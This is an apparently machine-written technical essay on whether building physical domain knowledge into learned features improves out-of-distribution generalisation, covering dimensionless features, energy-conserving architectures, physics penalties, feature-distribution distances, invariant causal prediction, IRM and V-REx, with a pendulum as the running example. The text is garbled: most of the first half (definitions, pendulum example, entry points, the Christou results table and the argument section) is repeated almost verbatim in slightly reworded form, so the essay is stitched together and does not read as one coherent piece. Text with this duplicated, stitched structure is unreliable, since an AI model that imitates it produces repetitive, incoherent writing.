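# Does building domain knowledge into learned features improve out-of-distribution generalisation, and how can the claim be tested?

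## What it means to build domain knowledge into learned features

In machine learning, building domain knowledge into a model means using something people already know about the subject, such as a law of physics, a symmetry or a causal diagram, to restrict what the model can learn. In their survey *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) require that this knowledge exist before learning starts and come from somewhere other than the training data. Researchers build it in for several reasons, including to make up for scarce data and to avoid predictions that break natural laws. The most important reason here is that models often do well under the conditions that produced their training data and badly under others. Knowledge that holds under both might close part of that gap.

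### Models, features and domains

A model is a function $f$ that predicts a label $y$ from an input $x$. Training adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, to make a training loss small. The loss averages a penalty $\ell(f(x),y)$ for wrong predictions over examples with known labels. Most models compute the prediction in stages, and the intermediate quantities are called features. We can write $f(x)=h(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ turns the raw input into features and $h$ turns the features into a prediction. An engineer can fix $\varphi$ in advance or let training determine it.

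A pendulum makes a convenient example. Its angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

$$\ddot\theta=-\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta,$$

where $L$ is the length of the rod, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and the two dots stand for acceleration. A small swing takes $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ seconds, which is about 2.0 seconds for a rod of 1 m and 2.5 seconds for a rod of 1.5 m. Suppose a model takes the present angle and angular speed and predicts the next twenty seconds of motion. All its training data come from the 1 m rod, and then someone uses it on the 1.5 m rod.

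Each rod length is a domain, or environment: a set of conditions under which people collect data. A domain can equally be one hospital or one climate. Domain $e$ has its own probability distribution $P_e$ over inputs and labels, and the error of the model in that domain is

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

the average penalty over examples from $e$. In-distribution error is $R_e$ on fresh examples from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is $R_e$ for a domain with a different distribution. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, take as their goal the smallest possible value of the worst $R_e$ over all domains. They add that no method can achieve this for arbitrary domains, so some assumption about how the domains differ has to come from outside the data.

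A test distribution can differ from the training distribution in its inputs or in the relation between inputs and labels. If the test pendulum starts from wide angles more often than the training pendulum did but hangs on the same rod, only the distribution of inputs has changed, which Robey and colleagues call covariate shift. If the rod is longer and the model has no input for length, the same angle and speed lead to a different motion, so the relation between input and label has changed. This is concept shift. If the model does receive length as an input, the relation is stable again because one equation covers every rod, but a model with examples only near 1 m must extrapolate to 1.5 m. This is still formally covariate shift, but it is much harder than a change in how often familiar angles occur.

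Experimenters create this last situation on purpose. *Disentangled Generative Models for Robust Prediction of System Dynamics* (2021) trains on videos of pendulums with rods of 1.20 to 1.40 m, then extends the range to 1.45 m for an easy OOD test and 1.50 m for a hard one. Giving the model the relevant number is not enough either. In *PhysiCalWorld* (2026), a predictor that received the true physical parameters as extra inputs was more accurate in-distribution, but its performance deteriorated sharply once the damping left the training interval in either direction. It had more information than its rival, but nothing restricted how it used that information.

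### Three places where knowledge can enter

Surveys differ in how they classify the ways of adding domain knowledge to a model. Von Rueden and colleagues classify them by where the knowledge enters, which can be the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm, or a final check on the output. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for predicting equipment failure, divides them into observational, inductive and learning biases. For features, the useful distinction is whether the knowledge enters through a fixed transformation of the inputs, the architecture of the model, or a penalty in the loss.

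A fixed transformation replaces the raw input with features $\varphi_K$ that the knowledge dictates, leaving only $h$ to learn:

$$f(x)=h(\varphi_K(x)).$$

Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, derive such features from the rule that a physical relationship cannot depend on the choice of units. They form products of powers of the inputs in which all units cancel. The number of independent products equals the number of inputs minus the number of independent units. For the pendulum, take the starting angle, the starting angular speed, time, length, gravity and mass. Six inputs and three units (kilograms, metres, seconds) leave three features: the starting angle $\theta_0$, the rescaled speed $\dot\theta_0\sqrt{L/g}$ and the rescaled time $\tau=t\sqrt{g/L}$. Mass drops out, because no other input contains kilograms to cancel it. In rescaled time the equation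 of motion becomes

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{d\tau^2}=-\sin\theta,$$

and the length has gone. The 1 m rod and the 1.5 m rod are now the same pendulum.

This works only if the rescaled data also cover the same range. *LeHami* (2026), which trains one model on rods of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 m, draws starting speeds in proportion to $\sqrt{g/L}$ for this reason. The same condition applies to control. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) adapts a pendulum controller to a new rod by rescaling speeds and torques. *Dimensionless Policies based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (2023) shows that a table of optimal torques transfers to another mass and length if the two problems are dimensionally similar. Among other things, the ratio of the motor's maximum torque to the gravitational torque must be the same in both, so a longer rod with the same motor is a different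 problem even after rescaling.

The second entry point is the architecture. Here the designer restricts the model to a set $\mathcal{F}_K$ of functions that all satisfy the law, and training chooses among them. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, have a network learn a potential energy $V(\theta)$ and compute the acceleration from its slope:

$$\ddot\theta=-\frac{dV}{d\theta}.$$

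The total energy $\tfrac12\dot\theta^2+V(\theta)$ then changes at the rate $\dot\theta(\ddot\theta+dV/d\theta)$, which is zero for any learned $V$, apart from a small numerical integration error. A designer can build in a symmetry the same way, by using equivariant layers. For rotational symmetry, each layer's output rotates whenever its input does.

Finally, knowledge can enter as a penalty. von Rueden and colleagues write the general form as an extra term in the training loss. Leaving out the usual term that discourages overcomplicated functions, it is

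$$\min_f\ \sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\sum_i L_K(f(x_i),x_i),$$

where $L_K$ measures how badly the prediction violates the known equation and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. For the pendulum, $L_K$ could be the square of $\ddot\theta+(g/L)\sin\theta$ along the predicted motion. The term needs no labels, so one can evaluate it at points where nobody took a measurement.

A penalty is a soft constraint, so the model may violate it to some degree in exchange for a better fit. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that a penalty does not guarantee that the constraint is satisfied, either during training or in later use. A restricted architecture imposes a hard constraint, which holds exactly for every input. A fixed transformation does the same, provided the model does not also receive the raw inputs. The review *Physics-informed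 machine learning for combustion* (2025) advises trying hard constraints first and using soft ones when the requirement is loose, or when the hard version is awkward to build or slows the optimisation too much.

But a hard constraint can hold reliably and still rule out few wrong predictions for the case at hand. The energy architecture guarantees that the model conserves some energy, but not that this energy is the right one. After training on the 1 m rod, the learned $V$ contains that rod's value of $g/L$, so on the 1.5 m rod the model will precisely conserve the wrong quantity.

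### Two claims that can come apart

The case for building knowledge into features contains two claims. The stability claim is that the constraint makes features, or errors, vary less from domain to domain. The accuracy claim is that the constraint lowers $R_e$ in a domain absent from training. A test of the accuracy claim should compare the constrained model with an unconstrained twin, a model with the same data, size and tuning but without the constraint.

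Neither claim implies the other. For example, a feature that always equals zero has the same distribution in every domain but predicts nothing. "Invariance" can mean that a feature's distribution stays the same across domains or that its relation to the label does, and either can hold without the other.

Christou and colleagues ran an experiment very close to the running example. A frozen network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two video frames, and a second network computes the motion for 400 steps, or 20 seconds. One version of the second network has the energy structure described above, and the other predicts acceleration without that structure. Both versions use the same training data and integrator, and both have 132,609 parameters. The test lengthens the rod by half without changing its appearance in the frames, so the model cannot detect the change. The errors below are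 averages over five training runs.

| Source of training targets | Rod | Angle error with energy structure (rad) | Angle error of unconstrained twin (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's accelerations | 1 m | 0.215 | 0.248 |
| Simulator's accelerations | 1.5 m | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Estimates from video frames | 1 m | 0.512 | 0.625 |
| Estimates from video frames | 1.5 m | 0.971 | 0.683 |

The structure helps in every run at the training length but in none at the new length. An error near 1 radian is about what a forecast that keeps the old period would produce, because over 20 seconds it would get nearly two full swings ahead of the real pendulum. With targets estimated from video, the structured model predicts the angle clearly worse than its twin on the long rod, although it obeys the conservation law better, with less than a third of the twin's error in physical energy (1.98 against 6.87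 in the simulator's units).

A model can also lose more accuracy out of distribution than a baseline and still be more accurate there. For a pendulum with friction, the physics-based model of Christou and colleagues had an acceleration error of 0.41 rad/s² at the training rod length and 2.74 on a longer rod, while a baseline that forecast visual features scored 10.12 and 9.91. This comparison should not count as evidence for the energy structure, because the baseline lacked both the mechanical equations and the acceleration labels used to train them. In a comparison with a matched baseline that had the same labels, the two angle errors on the longer rod were almost identical, at 0.3355 and 0.3352 radians.

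### The argument and its premises

The argument for both claims begins with the many regularities in training data that predict the label. Some follow from laws, and others are accidents of the conditions, such as a two-second period specific to one pendulum rod. The training loss rewards both kinds equally. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that, when noise is large enough, no test on the training range can reliably separate two processes that nearly agree there, however much they diverge outside it. Choosing between them therefore requires information beyond the data, and laws and symmetries are good candidates because they hold where accidental correlations do not. On this argument, features tied to a law cannot pick up the accidental regularities, so they vary less between domains, and a predictor fitted to them in one domain should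 still be right in the next.

Robey and colleagues give a provable version of this. Suppose each domain only transforms an underlying input $x$ into $G(x,e)$, as a hospital's staining changes the colours of a tissue image, and suppose the label does not depend on the transformation. If the model satisfies $f(x)=f(G(x,e))$ for every domain, then $R_e(f)$ is the same in all of them, so low error in one means low error in all. The result does not guarantee that a model with this property can reach low error. They also reported that, as of 2021, algorithms that search the data for features with a stable relation to the label had not significantly beaten ordinary training. I think this is a reason to take the invariance from established knowledge instead, but it is also some reason to doubt that invariance was what ordinary training lacked.

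## What it means to build domain knowledge into learned features

Building domain knowledge into a machine-learning model means using what people already know about a subject, such as a law of physics, a symmetry or a diagram of what causes what, to restrict what the model can learn. In their survey *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) require that this knowledge exist in advance and come from somewhere other than the training data. Researchers want it because data are scarce or because models make predictions that break natural laws, among other reasons. They also want it because a model often does well under the conditions that produced its training data and badly elsewhere, and knowledge that holds in both settings might close part of that gap.

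### Models, features and domains

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a prediction of a label $y$. Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to make a training loss small. This loss is the average, over examples with known labels, of a penalty $\ell(f(x),y)$ for wrong predictions. Most models compute the prediction in stages, and the intermediate quantities are called features. We can write $f(x)=h(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ turns the raw input into features and $h$ turns the features into a prediction. An engineer can fix $\varphi$ in advance or let training determine it.

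A pendulum makes a convenient example. Its angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

$$\ddot\theta=-\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta,$$

where $L$ is the length of the rod, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and the two dots stand for acceleration. A small swing takes $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ seconds, which is about 2.0 seconds for a rod of 1 m and 2.5 seconds for a rod of 1.5 m. Suppose a model takes the present angle and angular speed and predicts the next twenty seconds of motion. All its training data come from the 1 m rod, and then someone uses it on the 1.5 m rod.

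Each rod length is a domain, or environment: a set of conditions under which people collect data. A domain can equally be one hospital or one climate. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, warn physicists of a common case, the classifier that learns from simulated data and may not generalise to real data. Domain $e$ has its own probability distribution $P_e$ over inputs and labels, and the error of the model there is

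$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

the average penalty over examples from $e$. In-distribution error is $R_e$ on fresh examples from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is $R_e$ for a domain with a different distribution. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, set the goal of making the worst $R_e$ over all domains as small as possible. They add that no method can generalise to arbitrary domains, so some assumption about how the domains differ has to come from outside the data.

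Training and test distributions can differ in more than one way. If the test pendulum starts from wide angles more often than the training pendulum did but hangs on the same rod, only the distribution of inputs has changed, which Robey and colleagues call covariate shift. If the test rod is longer and the model has no input for length, the same angle and speed lead to a different motion. The relation between input and label has then changed, which is concept shift. If length is an input, the relation is stable because one equation covers every rod, but a model trained only on lengths near 1 m must extrapolate to 1.5 m. This is formally still covariate shift, but it is much harder to handle than a new mix of familiar angles.

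Experimenters create this last situation on purpose. *Disentangled Generative Models for Robust Prediction of System Dynamics* (2021) trains on videos of pendulums with rods of 1.20 to 1.40 m, then extends the range to 1.45 m for an easy OOD test and 1.50 m for a hard one. Giving the model the relevant number is also not enough. In *PhysiCalWorld* (2026), a predictor received the true physical parameters as extra inputs, but nothing restricted how it used them. It was more accurate in-distribution, but its performance deteriorated sharply once the damping left the training interval in either direction.

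### Three places where knowledge can enter

Surveys classify the methods differently. Von Rueden and colleagues sort them by whether knowledge enters through the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm, or a final check on the output. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for predicting equipment failure, sorts them into observational, inductive and learning biases. For features, the useful division is between a fixed transformation of the inputs, the model's architecture, and a penalty in the loss.

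A fixed transformation replaces the raw input with features $\varphi_K$ that follow from the knowledge, leaving only $h$ to learn:

$$f(x)=h(\varphi_K(x)).$$

Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, derive such features from the rule that a physical relationship cannot depend on the choice of units. They form products of powers of the inputs in which all units cancel. The number of independent products equals the number of inputs minus the number of independent units. For the pendulum, take the starting angle, the starting angular speed, time, length, gravity and mass. Six inputs and three units (kilograms, metres, seconds) leave three features: the starting angle $\theta_0$, the rescaled speed $\dot\theta_0\sqrt{L/g}$ and the rescaled time $\tau=t\sqrt{g/L}$. Mass drops out, because no other input contains kilograms to cancel it. In rescaled time the equation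 of motion becomes

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{d\tau^2}=-\sin\theta,$$

and the length has gone. The 1 m rod and the 1.5 m rod are now the same pendulum.

This works only if the rescaled data also cover the same range of values. *LeHami* (2026), which trains one model on rods of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 m, therefore draws starting speeds in proportion to $\sqrt{g/L}$. Control problems have a similar requirement. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) adapts a pendulum controller to a new rod by rescaling speeds and torques. *Dimensionless Policies based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (2023) states that a table of optimal torques transfers to another mass and length if the two problems are dimensionally similar. Among other things, the ratio of the motor's maximum torque to the torque of gravity must be the same. Lengthening the rod without changing the motor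 changes this ratio, so the problem is different even after rescaling.

Knowledge can also enter through the architecture. Here the designer restricts the model to a set of functions that all satisfy the law, $f\in\mathcal{F}_K$, and training chooses among them. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, have a network learn a potential energy $V(\theta)$ and compute the acceleration from its slope:

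$$\ddot\theta=-\frac{dV}{d\theta}.$$

The total energy $\tfrac12\dot\theta^2+V(\theta)$ then changes at the rate $\dot\theta(\ddot\theta+dV/d\theta)$, which is zero for any learned $V$, so the computed energy changes only through the small error of numerical integration. A designer can build in a symmetry the same way, by using equivariant layers. For rotational symmetry, the output of each layer rotates whenever its input does.

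The remaining option is a penalty. von Rueden and colleagues write it as an extra term in the training loss. Without the usual term that discourages overcomplicated functions, the problem is

$$\min_f\ \sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\sum_i L_K(f(x_i),x_i),$$

where $L_K$ measures how badly the prediction violates the known equation and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. For the pendulum, $L_K$ could be the square of $\ddot\theta+(g/L)\sin\theta$ along the predicted motion. The term needs no labels, so one can evaluate it at points where nobody took a measurement.

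A penalty is a soft constraint because training can accept some violation in exchange for a better fit. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that a penalty does not guarantee that the constraint will hold, during training or in later use. A restricted architecture imposes a hard constraint, which holds exactly for every input. So does a fixed transformation, provided the model does not also receive the raw inputs. The review *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) advises trying hard constraints first and using soft ones when the requirement is loose, or when a hard constraint is difficult to build or slows the optimisation too much.

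But "hard" describes only how reliably a constraint holds. The energy architecture guarantees that the model conserves some energy, which may not be the right one. After training on the 1 m rod, the learned $V$ contains that rod's value of $g/L$, so on the 1.5 m rod the model will precisely conserve the wrong quantity.

### Two claims that can come apart

The case for building knowledge into features contains two claims. The stability claim is that the constraint makes features, or errors, vary less from domain to domain. The accuracy claim is that the constraint lowers $R_e$ in a domain absent from training. A fair test of the accuracy claim compares the constrained model with an unconstrained twin, which has the same data, size and tuning but lacks the constraint.

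Neither claim implies the other. For example, a feature that always equals zero has the same distribution in every domain but predicts nothing. "Invariance" can mean that a feature's own distribution stays the same across domains or that its relation to the label does, and either can hold without the other.

Christou and colleagues ran an experiment very close to the running example. A frozen network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two video frames, and a second network then computes the motion for 400 steps, or 20 seconds. One version of the second network has the energy structure described above, and the other predicts acceleration without that constraint. Both versions use the same training data, integrator and number of parameters (132,609). The test lengthens the rod by half but keeps its appearance in the frames the same, so the change can't be detected from the input.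 The errors below are averages over five training runs.

| Source of training targets | Rod | Angle error with energy structure (rad) | Angle error of unconstrained twin (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's accelerations | 1 m | 0.215 | 0.248 |
| Simulator's accelerations | 1.5 m | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Estimates from video frames | 1 m | 0.512 | 0.625 |
| Estimates from video frames | 1.5 m | 0.971 | 0.683 |

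The structure lowers the angle error in every run at the training length, but in none at the new length. An error near 1 radian is roughly what one would expect from a forecast that keeps the old period, because over 20 seconds such a forecast gets nearly two full swings ahead of the real pendulum. With targets estimated from video, the structured model predicts the angle clearly worse than its unstructured twin on the long rod, although it obeys the conservation law better, with an error in physical energy of 1.98 against 6.87 in the simulator's units.

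A model can also lose more accuracy than its baseline under a shift and still be the more accurate of the two. For a pendulum with friction, the physics-based model of Christou and colleagues had an acceleration error of 0.41 rad/s² at the training length and 2.74 on a longer rod, while a baseline that forecast visual features scored 10.12 and 9.91. This comparison is weak evidence for the energy structure, because the baseline also lacked the mechanical equations and the acceleration labels used to train them. The physics-based model showed no advantage over a matched model trained with the same labels, as the two angle errors on the longer rod were 0.3355 and 0.3352 radians.

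### The argument and its premises

Training data contain many regularities that predict the label. Some follow from laws, and others are accidents of the conditions, such as a two-second period that belongs to one rod. Learning either kind lowers the training loss. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove that, when noise is large enough, no test on the training range can reliably separate two processes that nearly agree there, however much they diverge outside it. The choice between them therefore has to rest on something other than the data. Laws and symmetries are good candidates because they hold where accidental correlations do not. If the features are tied to the law, they cannot encode the accidents. They then vary less between domains, and a predictor fitted to them in one domain should still be right in the next.

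Robey and colleagues give a provable version of this. Suppose each domain only transforms an underlying input $x$ into $G(x,e)$, as a hospital's staining changes the colours of a tissue image, and the label does not depend on the transformation. If the model satisfies $f(x)=f(G(x,e))$ for every domain, then $R_e(f)$ is the same in all of them, so low error in one domain means low error in every domain. This does not show that a model with this property can reach low error in any domain. They also reported, as of 2021, that algorithms that search the data for features with a stable relation to the label had not significantly outperformed ordinary training. That is a reason to take the invariance from established knowledge instead, but also some reason to doubt that invariance is what ordinary training lacks.

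*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation* (2025) offers a different defence based on mutual information, which measures how much the fitted parameters depend on the particular training set. The less they depend on it, the smaller the expected gap between training error and true error, and a physical prior should reduce this dependence. But mutual-information bounds on this gap usually assume that training and test data share a distribution. They explain why knowledge helps when data are scarce, but do not by themselves show that it helps in a new domain.

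The main argument for building in domain knowledge holds only if that knowledge is true in the new domain, concerns what shifts, and leaves the model enough information to predict. Each of these conditions can fail, even in a system as simple as a pendulum.

Domain knowledge may be only approximately true. For example, a common approximation gives a pendulum the same period whatever the size of its swing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* that the period lengthens by 7.1% between swings of 10° and 60°, so a model that must keep a fixed period will do well on small swings and drift on large ones. Partly correct knowledge can also do harm. In a synthetic task with four interacting periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues applied the correct transformation to only some of the inputs. The OOD error was between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353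 with no transformation.

Relevance is easier to overlook. Conservation of energy is true of a frictionless pendulum at any length, but it did not help with the longer rod above because it does not determine the value of $g/L$. It also does not protect against a change in appearance. When Christou and colleagues changed only the colour of the pendulum's bob, the angle error of their physics-based model rose from 0.22 to 0.90 radians, about the same as the baseline's 0.88. The mechanics were still correct, but the model has to estimate its starting state from the image.

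Rescaling time removes the length from the problem, so anyone who wants a forecast in seconds has to put it back. Li and colleagues show the effect of using the wrong length for lamps that hang from a ceiling during an earthquake. The exact equation of motion errs by 11.5 mm with the right length and by 175 to 214 mm with a wrong one. Given the same wrong length, Wan, a pretrained video generator that they trained further on such scenes with no physics term in the loss, errs by 38 to 39 mm, because it takes the length from the picture.

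Wan also extrapolates. Its training rods ran from 0.81 to 1.51 m, and when it was tested on rods of 0.70 and 1.76 m, the length implied by its motion fell outside the training range, on the correct side, in all 36 tests. Two networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on the same videos had about half of Wan's error on validation cases, but did this in only 14 to 18 of the 36 tests. Broad pretraining can therefore provide some of the benefit expected from a constraint, and a constrained model that has beaten only a small network trained from scratch has not been tested against the strongest alternative.

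## Testing invariance: how much features and errors vary across domains

Testing whether a constraint makes a model more stable requires first deciding what should stay the same across domains. This could be the distribution of the features $\varphi(x)$, the relation between the features and the label $y$, or the error $R_e$. The same model can be stable by one of these measures and unstable by another.

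### Comparing feature distributions

Suppose a model computes one feature, and we collect its values at two hospitals. Sorting them into the same bins gives two lists of proportions, $p_i$ and $q_i$. The Hellinger distance between the lists is

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

It is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The Jensen-Shannon distance has the same range. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, define it by comparing each list with their average, $m_i=(p_i+q_i)/2$:

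$$d_{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}.$$

The earth mover's distance between two histograms is the smallest average distance you would have to move the proportions in one, pictured as piles of earth, to turn it into the other.

The choice of distance can change the result. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at one hospital and between 2 and 3 at the other, the Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon distances are both 1. If the second range moves to between 10 and 11, they stay at 1, while the earth mover's distance rises from 2 to 10. The earth mover's distance is therefore more informative when domains do not overlap, as can happen between climates. But it depends on the units, so a constraint that merely divided every feature by ten would also divide this distance by ten. Putting both models' features on a common scale first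 prevents this.

Histograms become impractical with many features because the number of bins multiplies with each one. The usual alternative is to train a classifier to predict the domain from the features. If both domains supply equally many test examples and the classifier is right a fraction $a$ of the time, it separates the domains by $2a-1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is the largest separation that any classifier in a chosen family can achieve. Zhao and colleagues note that a family containing only constant guesses gives a divergence of zero for any two domains. Because a weak classifier may fail to identify the domain even when the features differ, the constrained model and its twin should be tested with the same classifier family.

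### Why aligned features can still fail

A constant feature passes all these tests, but its high error on the training domain would show that it is useless. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which error on the training domain does not reveal the problem.

In the training domain, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. In the new domain, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A rule that predicts 1 only for inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 is right in both domains. Suppose the learned feature is $x+1$ for the training inputs and $x-1$ for the new ones. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between their distributions is zero and no classifier can tell them apart. But the label is now 1 above 1/2 in the training domain and below 1/2 in the new one. At any feature value, a prediction that is right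 for one domain is wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1, and a predictor with no errors in the training domain is wrong on every example in the new one.

Matching the feature distributions also causes errors when label frequencies differ between domains. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease at one hospital and 50% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, the model must diagnose the same share of patients at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum based on the Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives a looser minimum of about 7 points for these hospitals. They also trained networks to recognise digits while penalising features that revealed which dataset an image came from. Accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and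 then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training dataset kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues study domain adaptation, in which the model sees unlabelled data from the new domain during training. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that even with such data, if the domains do not overlap, the best possible outcome cannot be distinguished from the worst using the observed data.

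Requiring invariance over more domains might seem safer, but it can remove useful information. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, consider features $Z$ that maximise

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j} I(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\}).$$

The first term is the features' information about the label $Y$. The sum adds up, over all pairs of domains, how much the features reveal about the domain $D$ once the label is known. Four domains give 6 pairs and eight give 28. No pair's contribution can be negative, so adding domains can only lower the best achievable value or leave it unchanged. If the features satisfy every condition exactly, adding domains cannot increase their information about the label either.

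In their experiments, accuracy in the new domain first rose and then fell as they added training domains. The fall does not follow from the theorem alone, because the lost information may have been an accidental correlation that the model was better off without. The training budget was also fixed, so spreading it over more domains may have contributed to the fall. However, their own method, which requires invariance only within groups of domains, held up better as the number of domains grew. This suggests that requiring invariance across all domains caused at least part of the fall. Built-in knowledge carries the same risk if it makes the features ignore a difference that matters for the label.

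### Comparing the relation between features and labels

Instead of matching the features, one can check whether they predict the label in the same way everywhere. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a statistical test called invariant causal prediction. They assume that some set $S$ of the inputs satisfies

$$Y^e=g(X_S^e,\varepsilon^e)$$

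in every domain $e$, with the same function $g$ and the same distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$, which is independent of $X_S^e$. The direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this as long as no domain interferes with $Y$ itself. In the linear version, one takes a candidate set of inputs and checks whether a single regression leaves residuals, the observed labels minus the predicted ones, with the same distribution in every domain. If the distributions differ by more than chance allows, one rejects the set. After trying every set, one keeps only the inputs common to all the sets that survive.

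Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with data on gene activity, some of it from experiments that knocked out other genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varies more in the knockout data, so a model with no inputs fails the test. When the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, is added as an input, the difference is no longer significant. But passing the test is weak evidence if the domains hardly differ, because if they were identical, the residuals could not differ between them, whichever inputs the model used.

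The same check works for features derived from domain knowledge. If we fit one predictor in rescaled time to pendulums with rods of different lengths, the residuals should look alike for every rod. A predictor that uses time in seconds and is not given the rod length should leave residuals that depend on the rod. A noisier sensor in one domain would also change the residuals, even if the average relation between features and label were the same across domains.

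Images have no short list of inputs to search through, so *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) made the invariance requirement part of training. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features $\varphi$ such that a single predictor $h$ is the best possible in every training domain. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) explains that, for the usual classification loss and an unrestricted $h$, this means the label is independent of the domain given the features. A causal diagram can supply other such independence conditions.

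The exact requirement is hard to optimise, so the practical version of IRM minimises

$$\sum_e R_e(f)+\lambda\sum_e\left(\left.\frac{\partial R_e(wf)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

The penalty checks whether multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in any domain. This is a much weaker test than checking whether any other predictor would do better. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows the consequence in a simplified image task. The label is +1 or −1, and the model predicts it from a digit's shape and colour. Shape fails to match the label 10% of the time in every domain. Colour fails to match it 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the new domain. The table gives half the mean squared error.

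| Predictor | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM with a very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version of IRM passes its own check in both training domains while relying on colour more than ordinary training does. Adding training domains does not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each. The failure was milder with real networks and images, where IRM did about as badly as ordinary training.

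The penalty can also vanish through overfitting. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that ordinary training can minimise it too, and that IRM quickly gets worse with larger models or less data. If a model fits every training example perfectly, rescaling its predictions cannot reduce its training loss in any domain. Its training errors are also all zero, so they have no variance across domains. Any measure of invariance should therefore use examples that the model did not train on.

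### Comparing the errors themselves

The simplest comparison is the variance of $R_e$ across domains. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues made it a training objective in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). Their method, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_e(f)).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary training, and a very large $\beta$ forces the errors to be nearly equal. A model that relies on an unstable feature, such as colour, should have different errors in domains where that feature is more or less reliable. On coloured digits, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy after the colour correlation reversed, against 17.1% for ordinary training. But it used settings from the original IRM experiments, and Kamath and colleagues note that those settings came from a search that used test accuracy. On four datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite, Krueger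 and colleagues selected models using only the training domains. V-REx then differed from ordinary training by at most 0.8 percentage points, and on one dataset it was worse.

An invented example shows what can go wrong when variance is the criterion. The numbers are percentages of wrong predictions.

| Model | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
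| Constrained | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 11.5 | 1.25 |
| Unconstrained twin | 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 | 4.25 |

The constrained model's error varies less across domains than the twin's, but even its lowest error is higher than the twin's highest. Yet the V-REx objective is $46+1.25\beta$ for the constrained model and $26+4.25\beta$ for the twin, so minimising it selects the constrained model whenever $\beta$ exceeds about 6.7.

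One argument for this preference comes from Krueger and colleagues, who assume that a new domain may exaggerate the differences among the training domains. They model the error on such a domain as a weighted sum of the training errors, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. If no weight can fall below −1, the worst case puts a weight of 4 on the hardest domain and −1 on each of the others. This gives $4\times13-10-12-11=19$ for the constrained model and $4\times9-4-8-5=19$ for the twin, so the two are tied. Under more extreme shifts, the constrained model, whose errors vary less, does better. The twin may therefore lose its lead if the shift in this direction is large enough, but we can't tell from the four errors whether such a shift will occur.

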